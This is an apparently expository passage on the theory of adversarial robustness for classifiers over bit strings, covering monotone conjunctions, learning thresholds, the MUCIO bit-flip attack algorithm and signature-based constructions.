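Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, explain small Hamming distances by the structure of neural networks. Their networks compute a piecewise-linear function from n real numbers to m scores, one for each class. Within one linear piece, changing m of the inputs is normally enough to move the m scores in any direction. By repeating this from piece to piece, an attacker can bring the scores of an input x to those of any example from another class. The same m inputs change each time, so the Hamming distance stays at m, or m + 1 with a spare input to get past places where the path is blocked. In a test on handwritten digits, with ten classes, they turned a 7 into any other digit by changing the same 11 of 784 pixels, and found no such attack with 10. They assume nothing about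 the distribution of inputs or the error rate, and the count they predict depends on the number of classes instead of √n. Harper's theorem gives 33 flips for 784 uniformly random bits and an error rate of 1%, and does not let the attacker choose the wrong label, but it covers every classifier. The network argument does not apply to bits, because it needs inputs that can take any real value, and it shows only that the prediction changes, not that the new prediction is wrong. Shamir and colleagues left open whether a similar argument works for Euclidean distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) obtained a result for that distance with an attacker who follows the network's gradient instead.

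## Working through one learned rule: monotone conjunctions

A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 when all of its chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. "Monotone" means that the rule never requires a bit to be 0. For example, a mail filter that blocks a message only if it contains a link, mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown sender is a monotone conjunction of three bits. These rules are simple enough that we can describe the error region exactly and count the flips under each definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues did this to see how much the definitions differ.

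### The error region of a conjunction

Suppose the classifier h and the ground truth c are both monotone conjunctions, with |h| and |c| variables. Their variables fall into three groups:

- m mutual variables, which are in both h and c
- u undiscovered variables, which are in c but not in h
- w wrong variables, which are in h but not in c.

So |c| = m + u and |h| = m + w.

An input is an error if it satisfies exactly one of the two rules. A uniformly random input satisfies c with probability 2^−(m+u), h with probability 2^−(m+w), and both with probability 2^−(m+u+w). The inputs that satisfy both belong to each of the first two groups, so we add the first two probabilities and subtract the third twice. The measure of the error region is

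μ = (2^w + 2^u − 2) × 2^−(m+u+w).

For example, let c be x1 AND x2 AND x3, and let h be x1 AND x2 AND x4. Then m = 2 and u = w = 1, so μ = 2/16, or 12.5%. The errors are the inputs where x1 and x2 are both 1 and x3 differs from x4.

### The number of flips under each definition

Under the prediction-change definition, the adversary only has to change the output of h. If some of h's variables are 0, the output is 0 and the adversary must turn all of those zeros into ones. If none are, the output is 1 and one flip is enough. A random input has |h|/2 zeros among these variables on average, and the second case has probability 2^−|h|, so the average robustness is exactly

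|h|/2 + 2^−|h|.

Under the corrupted-instance definition the count is similar, except that inputs the classifier already gets wrong need no flips. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average number of flips lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. A direct count gives the exact value, |h|/2 − w × 2^−(|c|+1) + 2^−(m+u+w). This is close to the lower bound when c is a single bit that h does not use, and it is never much above |h|/2.

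Under the error-region definition, the adversary needs an input that satisfies one rule and violates the other. Satisfying the rule with fewer variables still set to zero usually takes the fewest flips, so the number of flips depends mostly on the length of the shorter rule. Diochnos and colleagues show that if h and c differ, the average number of flips is at least min(|h|, |c|)/16 and at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|). The upper bound holds because satisfying the shorter rule takes at most min(|h|, |c|) flips, and if the resulting input also satisfies the longer rule, one more flip breaks that rule.

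An exact count is possible here as well. Let U be the number of zeros among the undiscovered variables and W the number among the wrong ones. The average is

m/2 + E[min(U, W)] + 2^−(u+w),

where the last term covers inputs with no zeros in either group. This is never more than half of min(|h|, |c|) plus half a flip.

None of these formulas contains n, because only the bits in h and c matter.

### Two learning algorithms under attack

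Diochnos and colleagues also measured the robustness of rules that two algorithms had learned from data. They used n = 100 uniformly random bits and 30 target lengths: 1 to 25, 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100. For each length they ran each algorithm 500 times, with a new random target and new training examples every time. They estimated the robustness of each learned rule by attacking 10,000 random inputs.

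The first algorithm, FIND-S, starts with the conjunction of all 100 variables. For each positive example (an input whose correct label is 1), it removes every variable that is 0 in that example, because the target cannot contain those variables. It never removes a target variable, so u is always 0.

Each run of FIND-S used 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee an error rate of at most ε = 1% with probability at least 1 − δ = 95%. This number comes from the formula (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ), where |H| = 2^100 − 1 is the number of possible conjunctions. But FIND-S learns only from positive examples, which are very rare when the target conjunction is long.

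| Target length | Expected positive examples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.09% |
| 12 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 14 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 16 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

With a 20-variable target, FIND-S therefore nearly always returns its starting rule, in which 80 of the 100 variables are wrong. The error rate is still only about 2^−20, or one in a million, because the rule outputs 0 on practically every input and 0 is nearly always correct.

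The definitions give very different figures for this rule. To make it output 1, an adversary has to turn every zero in the input into a one, which takes 50 flips on average. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both give this figure. Reaching an error takes 10 flips on average, because the adversary only has to turn the zeros among the target's 20 variables into ones. The correct label is then 1, but the classifier still outputs 0. The adversary can reach an error from any input with at most 21 flips, whereas changing the prediction on the all-zeros input takes 100.

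The measured curves have the same pattern. For targets of 20 or more variables, prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about |h|/2, and error-region robustness is about |c|/2.

This rule looks five times as robust when measured by prediction changes as it does under the error-region definition. But nearly all the attacks behind the figure of 10 flips change the correct label. The hybrid definition excludes those attacks, as well as the inputs that the rule gets wrong before any flip. The only input still at risk is the all-ones string, where both rules output 1 and flipping a wrong variable makes the classifier answer 0. The hybrid risk is therefore 2^−100 at any budget of one flip or more.

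The second algorithm, Swapping, comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. It holds one conjunction at a time and tests others made by adding, removing or swapping a variable. If one does clearly better on a sample, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise it keeps its current conjunction or moves to one that does about as well. In this experiment it uses at most 8 variables, which is always enough for some conjunction to have an error rate of 1% or less.

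For targets of 20 or more variables, all three definitions give nearly the same robustness for Swapping, about 4 flips. The typical mistake here is a false alarm. The adversary turns the zeros among h's 8 variables into ones, so the classifier answers 1, but the correct label is still 0 because most of the target's variables are untouched. This counts as a success under every definition. (The caption of the paper's Swapping plot lists length 100 among the targets with infinite error-region robustness. A rule of at most 8 variables cannot equal a 100-variable target, so this looks like a slip carried over from the FIND-S plot.)

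Diochnos and colleagues observe that FIND-S's rules are at least as resistant as Swapping's, and in most cases much more resistant. For long targets, FIND-S's rules are more resistant because a rule that almost never outputs 1 has a much smaller error region, not because FIND-S has learned more about the target.

### Comparison with the general bound

Harper's theorem limits the average number of flips needed to reach the error region for any classifier with a given error rate. The next table compares this limit with the actual figures for FIND-S when it returns all 100 variables.

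| Target length | Error rate | Average flips, error-region | Limit from Harper's theorem | Average flips, prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^−20 | 10 | 23.9 | 50 |
| 30 | 2^−30 | 15 | 29.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 2^−50 | 25 | 38.1 | 50 |
| 75 | 2^−75 | 37.5 | 45.6 | 50 |
| 99 | 2^−100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For a 20-variable target, the adversary needs less than half the flips that the general bound allows, because the error region is almost exactly a subcube, which expands much faster than a ball of the same size. For a 99-variable target, the error region is a single string, which is a ball of radius 0, so the rule attains the bound.

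The prediction-change figure of 50 is more than twice the limit in the first row. Measuring robustness by prediction change and comparing the result with the √n bound would therefore seem to refute Harper's theorem.

### Whether more data removes the error region

FIND-S can remove a wrong variable only when it sees a positive example in which that variable is 0. If the target has L variables, a random example is of this kind with probability 2^−(L+1). Gourdeau and colleagues deduce that

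2^(L+1) × ln(n/δ)

examples are enough for FIND-S to recover the target exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 100 and δ = 5%, this is 3,892 examples for 8 variables and 7,783 for 9. The experiment's 7,232 examples lie in between, and FIND-S did recover every target of up to 8 variables but not every target of 9.

Each extra variable in the target doubles the number of examples needed. A 20-variable target takes about 16 million examples, and a 50-variable target about 1.7 × 10^16. So more data removes the error region when the target is short, but nobody could collect enough for a long one.

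Long targets are protected differently, at least against a small flip budget. FIND-S can be wrong only on inputs that satisfy the target, and satisfying a long target takes many flips. Suppose the adversary can flip up to 6 of 100 bits. Only 0.7% of random inputs have 6 or fewer zeros among 25 given bits, so if the target has 25 or more variables, the error-region risk is below 1% even with no training data. Shorter targets need exact learning, for which about 255 million examples are enough. With that many examples, FIND-S keeps the risk below 1% for every target length, with 95% confidence. With only 7,232 examples, the risk for a 20-variable target is about 5.8%.

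Gourdeau and colleagues generalize this argument to prove that monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable even when an adversary can flip on the order of log n bits. Efficiently learnable means that the number of examples required grows no faster than some polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The result covers the uniform distribution and others in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

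### Why the threshold is log n

Gourdeau and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do the same for budgets that grow faster than log n. Their argument uses two possible targets, c1 and c2, which share no variables. Each has 2r variables, where r is the flip budget.

A random example satisfies each target with probability 2^−2r = 4^−r. If there are far fewer than 4^r examples, probably none satisfies either target. In that case, every label is 0 under both targets, so the learner has no information to choose between them.

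The adversary can still make the two targets disagree. On at least half of all inputs, r or fewer of c2's variables are 0. If the adversary flips these to 1, it satisfies c2 without changing any of c1's variables, so c1 still outputs 0, except on the very rare inputs that already satisfied it. The learner's classifier must then be wrong about one of the two targets on the altered input. Its risks under c1 and c2 therefore add up to at least the share of inputs on which the adversary can create a disagreement.

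We can apply this to the experiment with 100 bits, 7,232 examples and 20-variable targets. There is a 98.6% chance that no example satisfies either of two disjoint targets. With 10 flips, the adversary can change 83% of inputs into ones on which the two targets disagree. If each target is equally likely to be the true one, any learning algorithm has an expected error-region risk of at least about 41%, so the trouble with long targets is not specific to FIND-S.

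The general bound follows in the same way. With up to about 0.35 × 4^r examples, there is at least an even chance that every label is 0, and the expected risk stays above 10%. This limit is about 360,000 examples for 10 flips, 380 billion for 20, and 10^70 for 117, the number of flips that Harper's theorem gives for 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate. In their later paper on decision lists, Gourdeau and colleagues state that at least 2^(κr) examples are needed for any constant κ below 2, once n is large enough. Without an adversary, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn conjunctions. When r grows faster than log n, 4^r eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

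### Why log n does not conflict with √n

The √n bound and the log n threshold are compatible, although for 10,000 bits √n is 100 and log₂ n is only about 13. The √n bound limits the robustness of any classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, however its designer arrived at it. The log n threshold concerns how many random examples a learner needs to find a robust classifier. A robust classifier always exists in this setting because the target itself has no error region.

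The error rates differ too. Two disjoint 20-variable conjunctions disagree on only about two inputs in a million. At that error rate on 10,000 bits, Harper's theorem guarantees that about 231 flips are enough to reach half of all inputs. Here, 10 flips are enough to reach 83% of them, because the error region consists of two subcubes rather than a ball.

A learner can also withstand more than √n flips by learning the target exactly. In her thesis, Gourdeau shows that this is possible for parities, which output whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on half of all uniformly random inputs, so a learned parity with an error rate below 50% must be the right one. It then has no error region, so even n flips can't cause a mistake. Conjunctions are harder to learn exactly because two different ones can disagree on a vanishingly small share of inputs.

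Gourdeau and colleagues compare their data requirement with an earlier one that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody derived from concentration of measure. The earlier requirement is 2^Ω(r²/n) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. It applies to more classes of rules, but it gives a useful bound only once r reaches about √n, while the argument with two conjunctions gives one for a handful of flips.

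### When the inputs can have any distribution

Everything so far assumes uniform or nearly uniform inputs, but ordinary learning theory requires one algorithm that works for every input distribution. The earlier example of two bits that are always equal showed that a single flip can make this impossible under the error-region definition. Conjunctions have the same problem even when every string can occur.

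Suppose the target is either x1 alone or x1 AND x2. Let the first two bits each be 1 only once in a trillion inputs, and let the other bits be fair coin flips. A million training examples will almost certainly all begin with 00 and have the label 0 under both targets. Flipping the first bit of such an input produces a string that begins with 10, where the correct label is 1 under the first target and 0 under the second. Any answer the classifier gives on that string is wrong under one of the two targets, so the adversary can cause an error under that target with one flip.

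Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain either one function or two that disagree on every input. Any other class contains two functions that agree on one string and disagree on another. On a path of single bit flips from the first string to the second, some flip takes the functions from agreeing to disagreeing. If the distribution is concentrated on the string just before that flip, the learner rarely sees the difference, but an adversary can reach it with one flip. For any polynomial number of examples, the other strings can be made rare enough that the learner fails, even with unlimited computing power.

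### Decision lists and other rules

A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. For example, a spam filter might let through known senders before it checks for mentions of lotteries. In a k-decision list, each condition involves at most k bits. Every conjunction can be written as a decision list, so learning decision lists requires at least as much data as learning conjunctions, and the threshold for decision lists cannot be higher than log n.

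Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that k-decision lists can be learned efficiently against log n flips, for any fixed k. The main step is an upper bound on how much certain sets can expand, whereas Harper's theorem gives a lower bound. The error region between two lists is a union of sets, each consisting of the inputs that trigger a particular rule in one list and a particular rule in the other. Inputs in such a set must satisfy conditions that each involve at most k bits.

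If many of these requirements have no bits in common, a random input violates many of them, and log n flips cannot repair them all. If only a few do, fixing their bits splits the set into a manageable number of simpler ones, and the argument repeats with k − 1 in place of k. So if the ordinary error rate is small enough, the risk after log n flips is also small, and an ordinary learning algorithm with a stricter error target is enough.

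The result counts as efficient because the number of examples is polynomial in n, but the degree is very large. For uniform inputs it is of order k × 8^k × 2^(2k²), which is 32,768 for k = 2. Gourdeau's thesis gives a much smaller degree for monotone lists, of order 4k³, which is 32 for k = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a method designed for robustness from the start might need less data.

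The thesis collects the known thresholds, meaning the largest order of flip budget that still allows efficient learning from random examples.

| Class of rules | Inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | every distribution | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | uniform or similar | log n |
| Decision lists | uniform or similar | log n |
| Parities | uniform or similar | n |
| Majorities | uniform | n |
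| Linear classifiers | uniform or similar | open in 2023 |

Linear classifiers, or halfspaces, add up weighted bits and compare the total with a cutoff. They include conjunctions, so their robustness threshold is at most log n. A broader question is whether every algorithm that learns efficiently from uniform examples is automatically robust to log n flips. The answer was yes for every class Gourdeau and colleagues had studied by 2022.

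Computing time can be an obstacle even when data is plentiful. Gourdeau and colleagues showed this in 2019 with an artificial problem, in which they take a class that is hard to learn, repeat every input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as one extra bit. Ordinary learning is then trivial, since the classifier can read the last bit. But an adversary can flip that bit, so a learner who wants to withstand k flips has to solve the original hard problem from the repeated bits.

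### Learners that can ask questions

The log n threshold disappears if the learner can get the correct label of any string it chooses, which is called a membership query. The all-ones string satisfies every monotone conjunction, and changing one of its bits to 0 changes the label to 0 exactly when that bit is in the target. The learner can therefore identify any target on 100 bits with 100 queries, one per bit, whereas FIND-S may need 16 million random examples to learn a target with 20 variables.

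Membership queries are difficult to use because someone has to answer them. Gourdeau describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label images of handwritten characters produced by an algorithm, and many of the images meant nothing to them. Awasthi and colleagues therefore proposed local membership queries in 2013, which are limited to strings near a training example.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove that these local questions do not raise the threshold for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. The combined number of examples and questions must still grow exponentially with the flip budget. In a typical example, about half of a long target's variables are 0. Without knowing which ones, a learner is unlikely to set them all to 1 with a few flips, so the answer is nearly always 0.

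Local equivalence queries, a stronger kind of question, do help. The learner presents its current classifier and asks whether it is right on every string within a given distance of a training example. If not, the learner receives a string that the classifier gets wrong.

If that distance is even one flip less than the adversary's budget r, no learner can succeed on every distribution. Suppose every real input is the all-zeros string, and the target is either the AND of the first r bits or the AND of the first r + 1 bits. Both possible targets output 0 on every string the learner can ask about. But the adversary can use r flips to set the first r bits to 1, and on that string the first target outputs 1 while the second outputs 0.

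Gourdeau and colleagues show that conjunctions become learnable for every distribution and budget if the distance equals the budget. The learner starts with all the variables, as FIND-S does, and asks about each training example in turn. Its classifier can be wrong only by outputting 0 where the target outputs 1, so every counterexample removes at least one wrong variable. For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, the learner needs the same 7,232 examples as in the FIND-S experiment and at most 7,332 questions. This guarantees an error-region risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whereas the original experiment guaranteed only an ordinary error rate of 1%.

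Nobody has a perfect source of such answers, so Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating one with an adversary that searches for misclassified strings. This is then a form of adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data. A conjunction learner needs at most 100 counterexamples here, but each must be a real mistake, because a string whose correct label changed along with the prediction would mislead the learner.

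More recent work mostly concerns continuous inputs and prediction changes. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) explain that few inputs lie close to a halfspace's boundary, but the standard efficient method for learning a halfspace can return a classifier with a large share of inputs near its boundary. They add steps that smooth the classifier without increasing the order of the running time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives a related guarantee for normally distributed inputs. The learned classifier's error rate is nearly as low as the best in a given class, and the share of inputs within distance r of a change in its prediction is at most proportional to r.

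As the 100-variable FIND-S rule shows, a guarantee of this kind does not limit the error-region risk.

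## Finding the bit flips with an efficient algorithm

For 10,000 uniformly random bits and a 1% error rate, Harper's theorem guarantees that half of all inputs have an error within 117 flips, but it gives no way to find it. About 10^275 strings lie within 117 flips of an input, too many to check. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of n. A space has computational concentration of measure if an efficient algorithm can start from almost any point and find a nearby member of any set that is not too small.

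The search is easy for an attacker who knows that the rule is a simple one, such as a conjunction. It is harder when the attacker can only query an oracle to learn whether a given string is in the error region.

### Why sampling near the input fails

Suppose the error region consists of all strings with at most 5,000 ones out of 10,000 bits, and the input has 5,050 ones. Flipping any 50 of the ones reaches the error region. Fifty random flips reach it only if they all land on ones, which has a probability of about one in 10^15. With 117 random flips, at least 84 must land on ones, and the probability is about two in a million. For a million bits, with the threshold at 500,000 ones and an input that has 500,500, the probability that 1,164 random flips reach the error region is less than one in 10^49. Changing the number of ones by about √n takes a number of random flips proportional to n.

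An attacker who knew that errors have few ones would turn ones into zeros. Etesami and colleagues therefore hide which flips lead toward the error region by tossing a coin for each position to pick its preferred value. The error region is the set of strings in which at least half of the bits have their preferred values. Any flip the attacker tries is then about as likely to remove a preferred value as to add one.

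They proved that no list of queries written in advance works for every such region if the list has polynomial length and stays within n^(1−a) flips of the input, for some constant a > 0. "Works" here means succeeding on a constant share of inputs beyond the half that are already errors. (Their abstract calls these lower bounds exponential, but the theorem as stated excludes only polynomial numbers of queries.)

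Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help if all the queries stay near the input. Until the search succeeds, every answer is "no", so the attacker could have chosen all the queries in advance. To search efficiently, the attacker must therefore query distant strings, even though the goal is to find a nearby error. Patterns across many distant strings can guide the search. For example, if random strings that start with 1 are errors more often than those that start with 0, the attacker learns that 1 is the better first bit.

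### Changing a bit when it raises the chance by a set amount

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this idea in an algorithm that goes through the bits in order. At each step, let p be the probability of ending in the error region if the bits so far are fixed and the rest are random. At the start, p equals the measure μ of the error region, and after the last bit it is 1 or 0. For uniformly random bits, the algorithm does the following at each position.

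1. Estimate what p would become if the next bit were 0 and if it were 1. To do this, fill in the remaining bits at random many times and count how often the oracle reports an error.
2. If the better value raises p by at least a threshold λ, give the bit that value.
3. Otherwise leave the bit alone.

The algorithm needs another rule when a feature's values aren't equally likely, because a value that occurs 1% of the time might lower p by 0.099 while the usual value raises it by only 0.001. The algorithm also replaces any value that lowers p by λ or more.

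The algorithm fixes each bit before it processes the later ones, so it can miss the nearest point in the error region. Suppose the error region is {100, 011} and the input is 000. Since p is 1/4 for either value of the first bit, the algorithm leaves that bit at 0. Keeping the second bit at 0 would make p zero, while changing it to 1 would make p 1/2, so the algorithm flips it. It then flips the third bit and reaches 011 after two flips, although 100 was only one flip from the input.

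The untouched bits move p up and down by less than λ each, and these movements average out to zero. The attack fails only if together they lower p by at least μ. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sums whose steps may depend on earlier ones, limits the probability of this to exp(−μ²/(2nλ²)). The threshold λ must therefore be of order μ/√n or smaller. Since p cannot exceed 1, the algorithm can raise it by λ only about 1/λ times on average, which is of order √n/μ. The full bound on the average number of changes needed to reach a share μ' of inputs is

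(2/μ) × √(n ln(2/(1−μ'))).

Going from 50% to 99% on 10,000 bits takes at most 921 changes. Going from 1% to 99% gives a bound of about 46,000, which is useless because there are only 10,000 bits. In general, the bound exceeds n once μ falls below about 1/√n.

The algorithm can fail because its rule ignores small drops in p. Suppose the classifier errs when seven particular bits are all 1, so that μ is 0.78%, and let λ be 1/√n, or 1%. If the first of the seven bits is 0, p falls from 0.78% to zero. The algorithm ignores this drop because it is below the threshold, and can then no longer reach the error region. A much lower threshold would prevent this, but the algorithm would also flip bits that barely matter.

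The idea comes from attacks on coin-tossing protocols. According to *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020), an adversary with unlimited computing power who takes over about √n of the n parties, up to logarithmic factors, can force at least one of the two outcomes in any such protocol. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack runs in polynomial time, but the proven bound on its running time is of order n^12, or 10^48 steps for 10,000 bits, ignoring constant factors.

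### Using ratios instead of differences

Etesami and colleagues fixed the problem with small error regions by comparing ratios. Their algorithm, MUCIO (short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer"), sets a bit to its better value if that value multiplies p by at least e^λ, or if the bit's current value would multiply p by e^−λ or less. In the seven-bit example, a 1 doubles p and a 0 makes it zero, so MUCIO sets all seven bits to 1. This takes 3.5 flips on average, the fewest possible. Given exact values of p, MUCIO always ends in the error region because it never keeps a value that makes p zero.

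We bound the number of changes by tracking ln p. It rises from ln μ to ln 1 = 0, a total increase of ln(1/μ).

- Each bit that the algorithm sets adds about λ or more.
- A fair bit that it leaves alone multiplies p by 1 + t or 1 − t with equal probability, where t is at most about λ. The average change in ln p is ½ ln(1 − t²), or about −t²/2, so the bit costs at most about λ²/2.

At most n bits are left alone, which gives

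λ × E[changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Etesami and colleagues prove this inequality for any independent features. Rearranging it, the expected number of changes is at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), and then

E[changes] ≤ √(2n ln(1/μ)).

For μ = 1%, this is about 3.03√n, twice the bound of 1.52√n on the average distance to an error. With 10,000 bits, λ is 0.03, so the algorithm intervenes whenever a bit can raise p by about 3% of its value. It makes at most 303 changes on average.

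For uniformly random bits, the factor of two disappears because the calculation counts a change for every bit the algorithm sets, but half of those bits already have the right value. The average number of flips is therefore at most about 1.52√n, the same as the existence bound. This reduction doesn't apply to features with many possible values, because the best value may be rare.

The table gives these bounds on the average number of changes for n = 10,000. The differences column assumes an attacker who wants to reach 99% of inputs, and the ratio columns assume exact knowledge of p.

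| Measure of error region | Differences | Ratios, any independent features | Ratios, uniform bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 118 | 59 |
| 10% | 4,604 | 215 | 107 |
| 1% | no useful bound | 303 | 152 |
| 0.1% | no useful bound | 372 | 186 |
| 0.01% | no useful bound | 429 | 215 |

Some inputs need more changes than the average. Etesami and colleagues show that the probability of needing k or more is at most exp(nλ² − kλ)/μ. Choosing λ = k/(2n) and setting this equal to δ gives k = 2√(n ln(1/(μδ))). With μ and δ both 1%, 607 changes are enough for 99% of inputs, compared with the 304 that the existence bound guarantees. (The parameters at the end of their proof multiply the two logarithms instead of adding them, which gives about 842.)

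### Giving up when the chance is too small

In practice, the attacker has to estimate p by sampling. Estimating p with a typical error of 1% of its value takes about 10,000/p random strings, or a million when p is 1%. Leaving a bit unchanged can also lower p. If p fell to 10^−30, no feasible sample would contain an error, and the attacker could not tell which value of the next bit was better.

MUCIO therefore aborts if p falls below μe^−τ, for a cutoff parameter τ, and makes no further changes. With exact values of p, Azuma's inequality limits the probability of ever aborting to

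n × exp(−(τ − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

For 10,000 bits and μ = 1%, keeping this below 1% puts the cutoff at p ≈ 10^−11. More generally, Etesami and colleagues choose a cutoff of at least μ³δ/(2n), where δ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. The number of samples is therefore polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ.

This covers error rates such as 1/n, but not exponentially small ones, for which random samples would almost never contain an error.

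### What the attacker must have

The attack on a finished input requires independent features. Etesami and colleagues also prove a version for dependent features, but in that version the attacker makes changes while the input is being produced, and later features adjust to each change. In a finished file, the other features don't adjust. If two bits must always agree, an attacker who flips one must also flip the other, which adds to the number of changes.

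The attacker also needs an oracle for the error region, which means knowing the ground truth c as well as the classifier h. This is demanding because most queries are about random strings, which even an expert may be unable to label.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that the classifier's own output is enough under the prediction-change definition. If a classifier splits 10,000-bit strings evenly between two labels, the idealised version of MUCIO can move a random input to a chosen label with about 59 flips on average. MUCIO may need a great many queries, however. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries in terms of the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, a measure of how unpredictable they are. An attacker who can read the classifier's code may not need to sample at all.

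Both algorithms can also attack training data, with a training example in place of each bit. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 independent examples and there is a 1% chance that the resulting classifier gets a particular input wrong. Under the idealised bound, an attacker can make this failure certain by replacing 303 examples on average, and all the replacements can have correct labels. Because the algorithm processes the examples in order, the attacker can replace them as they arrive. But each query now requires training a new classifier.

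### Errors that only an unlimited attacker can find

When the bits depend on each other, errors can be nearby but infeasible to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs such problems using digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the private key.

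The construction starts with any classifier that has a low error rate but can be fooled with a few bit flips. In the new problem, each input has three parts: an original input x, a short signature of x, and the public key for checking the signature. Each input has its own key, which is encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer for x. An attack fails if the altered input is rejected.

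An attacker who changes x has to supply a new signature, which an efficient attacker cannot forge. The attacker could try to substitute a different public key and sign with its private key, but the error-correcting code makes this expensive, because decoding recovers the original key unless a constant fraction of the coded bits change. Even with a budget proportional to n, efficient attackers therefore do at most negligibly better than the original error rate. An attacker with unlimited computing time can find an x' that fools the old classifier and then try every possible signature. The only extra flips are those in the signature, whose length is at most a fixed power of log n. (Signatures this short need a stronger assumption, that some functions are exponentially hard to invert.)

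Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, cannot reject suspicious inputs. For these, Garg and colleagues make the label itself depend on a signature. Each input contains n copies of the signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil all n copies to change a 1 to a 0, which exceeds the budget, but needs to forge only one to change a 0 to a 1. The risk is practically zero against efficient attackers and at least 50% against attackers with unlimited computing power.

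These figures use the corrupted-instance definition. If the true label of an altered string is 1 whenever any copy is valid, the classifier is also right about the forged input. It then has no error region, so the example shows no gap under the error-region definition. The construction with rejection avoids this problem because an unlimited attacker can make the classifier give a wrong answer about x' itself.

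These problems do not contradict the polynomial-time attacks, because the signature depends on x and the key, whereas the attacks need independent bits. Making the bits uniformly random would not help the attacker either. A random string almost never has a valid signature, so the strings the classifier accepts and gets wrong have a measure μ smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. MUCIO's running time grows with 1/μ, so it is not efficient on a region this small. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes both kinds of result as relying on restrictive assumptions, either independent features or a requirement that attackers supply valid signatures.

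Garg and colleagues also prove that protection of this kind requires computationally hard problems. A logical formula can express whether the classifier gives any x' within the flip budget a label other than the original label y. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, and examples are easy to generate, then combining many such formulas gives puzzles that almost always have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve except with negligible probability. Proving such a gap without any assumptions would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can have this kind of protection.

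Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers and defenders who both have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has a successful attack or a successful defence if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. The attack is a single procedure that fools every sufficiently small defender with inputs that look natural to that defender. The defence is a published model, with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, that holds up against every sufficiently small attacker.

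The theorem does not require independent features, but its guarantees can be weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on only 10% of its inputs. The matching defence keeps errors to 25%, unless the rates at which its rule flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. The attacker can also flip any number of bits as long as it avoids detection, so the result does not bound how many bits an efficient attacker must change.

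## Testing whether a data distribution inherits the bound

The √n bound carries over from uniformly random strings to real inputs only if the real distribution is spread out enough. Independent features guarantee this, so independence is the first thing to check.

### Are the features independent?

For n independent features with any bias and any number of possible values, McDiarmid's inequality already gave a bound of 3.04√n on the number of changes needed to get from a set containing 1% of inputs to 99% of all inputs. Etesami and colleagues extend the result to features whose changes are weighted differently. The total weight of the changes is still of order √n if the squares of the individual weights add up to n.

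Readings from 10,000 independent sensors, each with its own false-alarm rate, pass this check. Ten thousand copies of one sensor's reading fail it, because the only possible inputs are all zeros and all ones, and an adversary has to flip every bit to turn one into the other.

Pairwise independence between features does not guarantee that a distribution inherits the bound. Suppose we toss ten fair coins and, for each of the 1,023 non-empty groups of coins, record whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of these 1,023 bits are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But only 1,024 different strings can occur, and any two of them differ in exactly 512 positions. If a classifier errs on 11 of these strings and nowhere else, its error rate is 1.07% and every other input is 512 flips from an error. For uniformly random strings, the same error rate would put at least half of all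 inputs within about 37 flips of an error.

### Are most bits usually zero?

Suppose an input has 1,000,000 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.00005. The number of ones then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, compared with a standard deviation of 500 for fair bits. Strings with at most 34 ones make up about 1.1% of the probability, and a typical input is only 16 flips away from them. For fair bits, the corresponding distance is about 1,163 flips.

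If each bit is 1 with probability p, a threshold-shaped error region of measure 1% is about 2.33√(np(1−p)) flips from a typical input. The table compares this distance with the typical distance between two unrelated inputs for a million bits.

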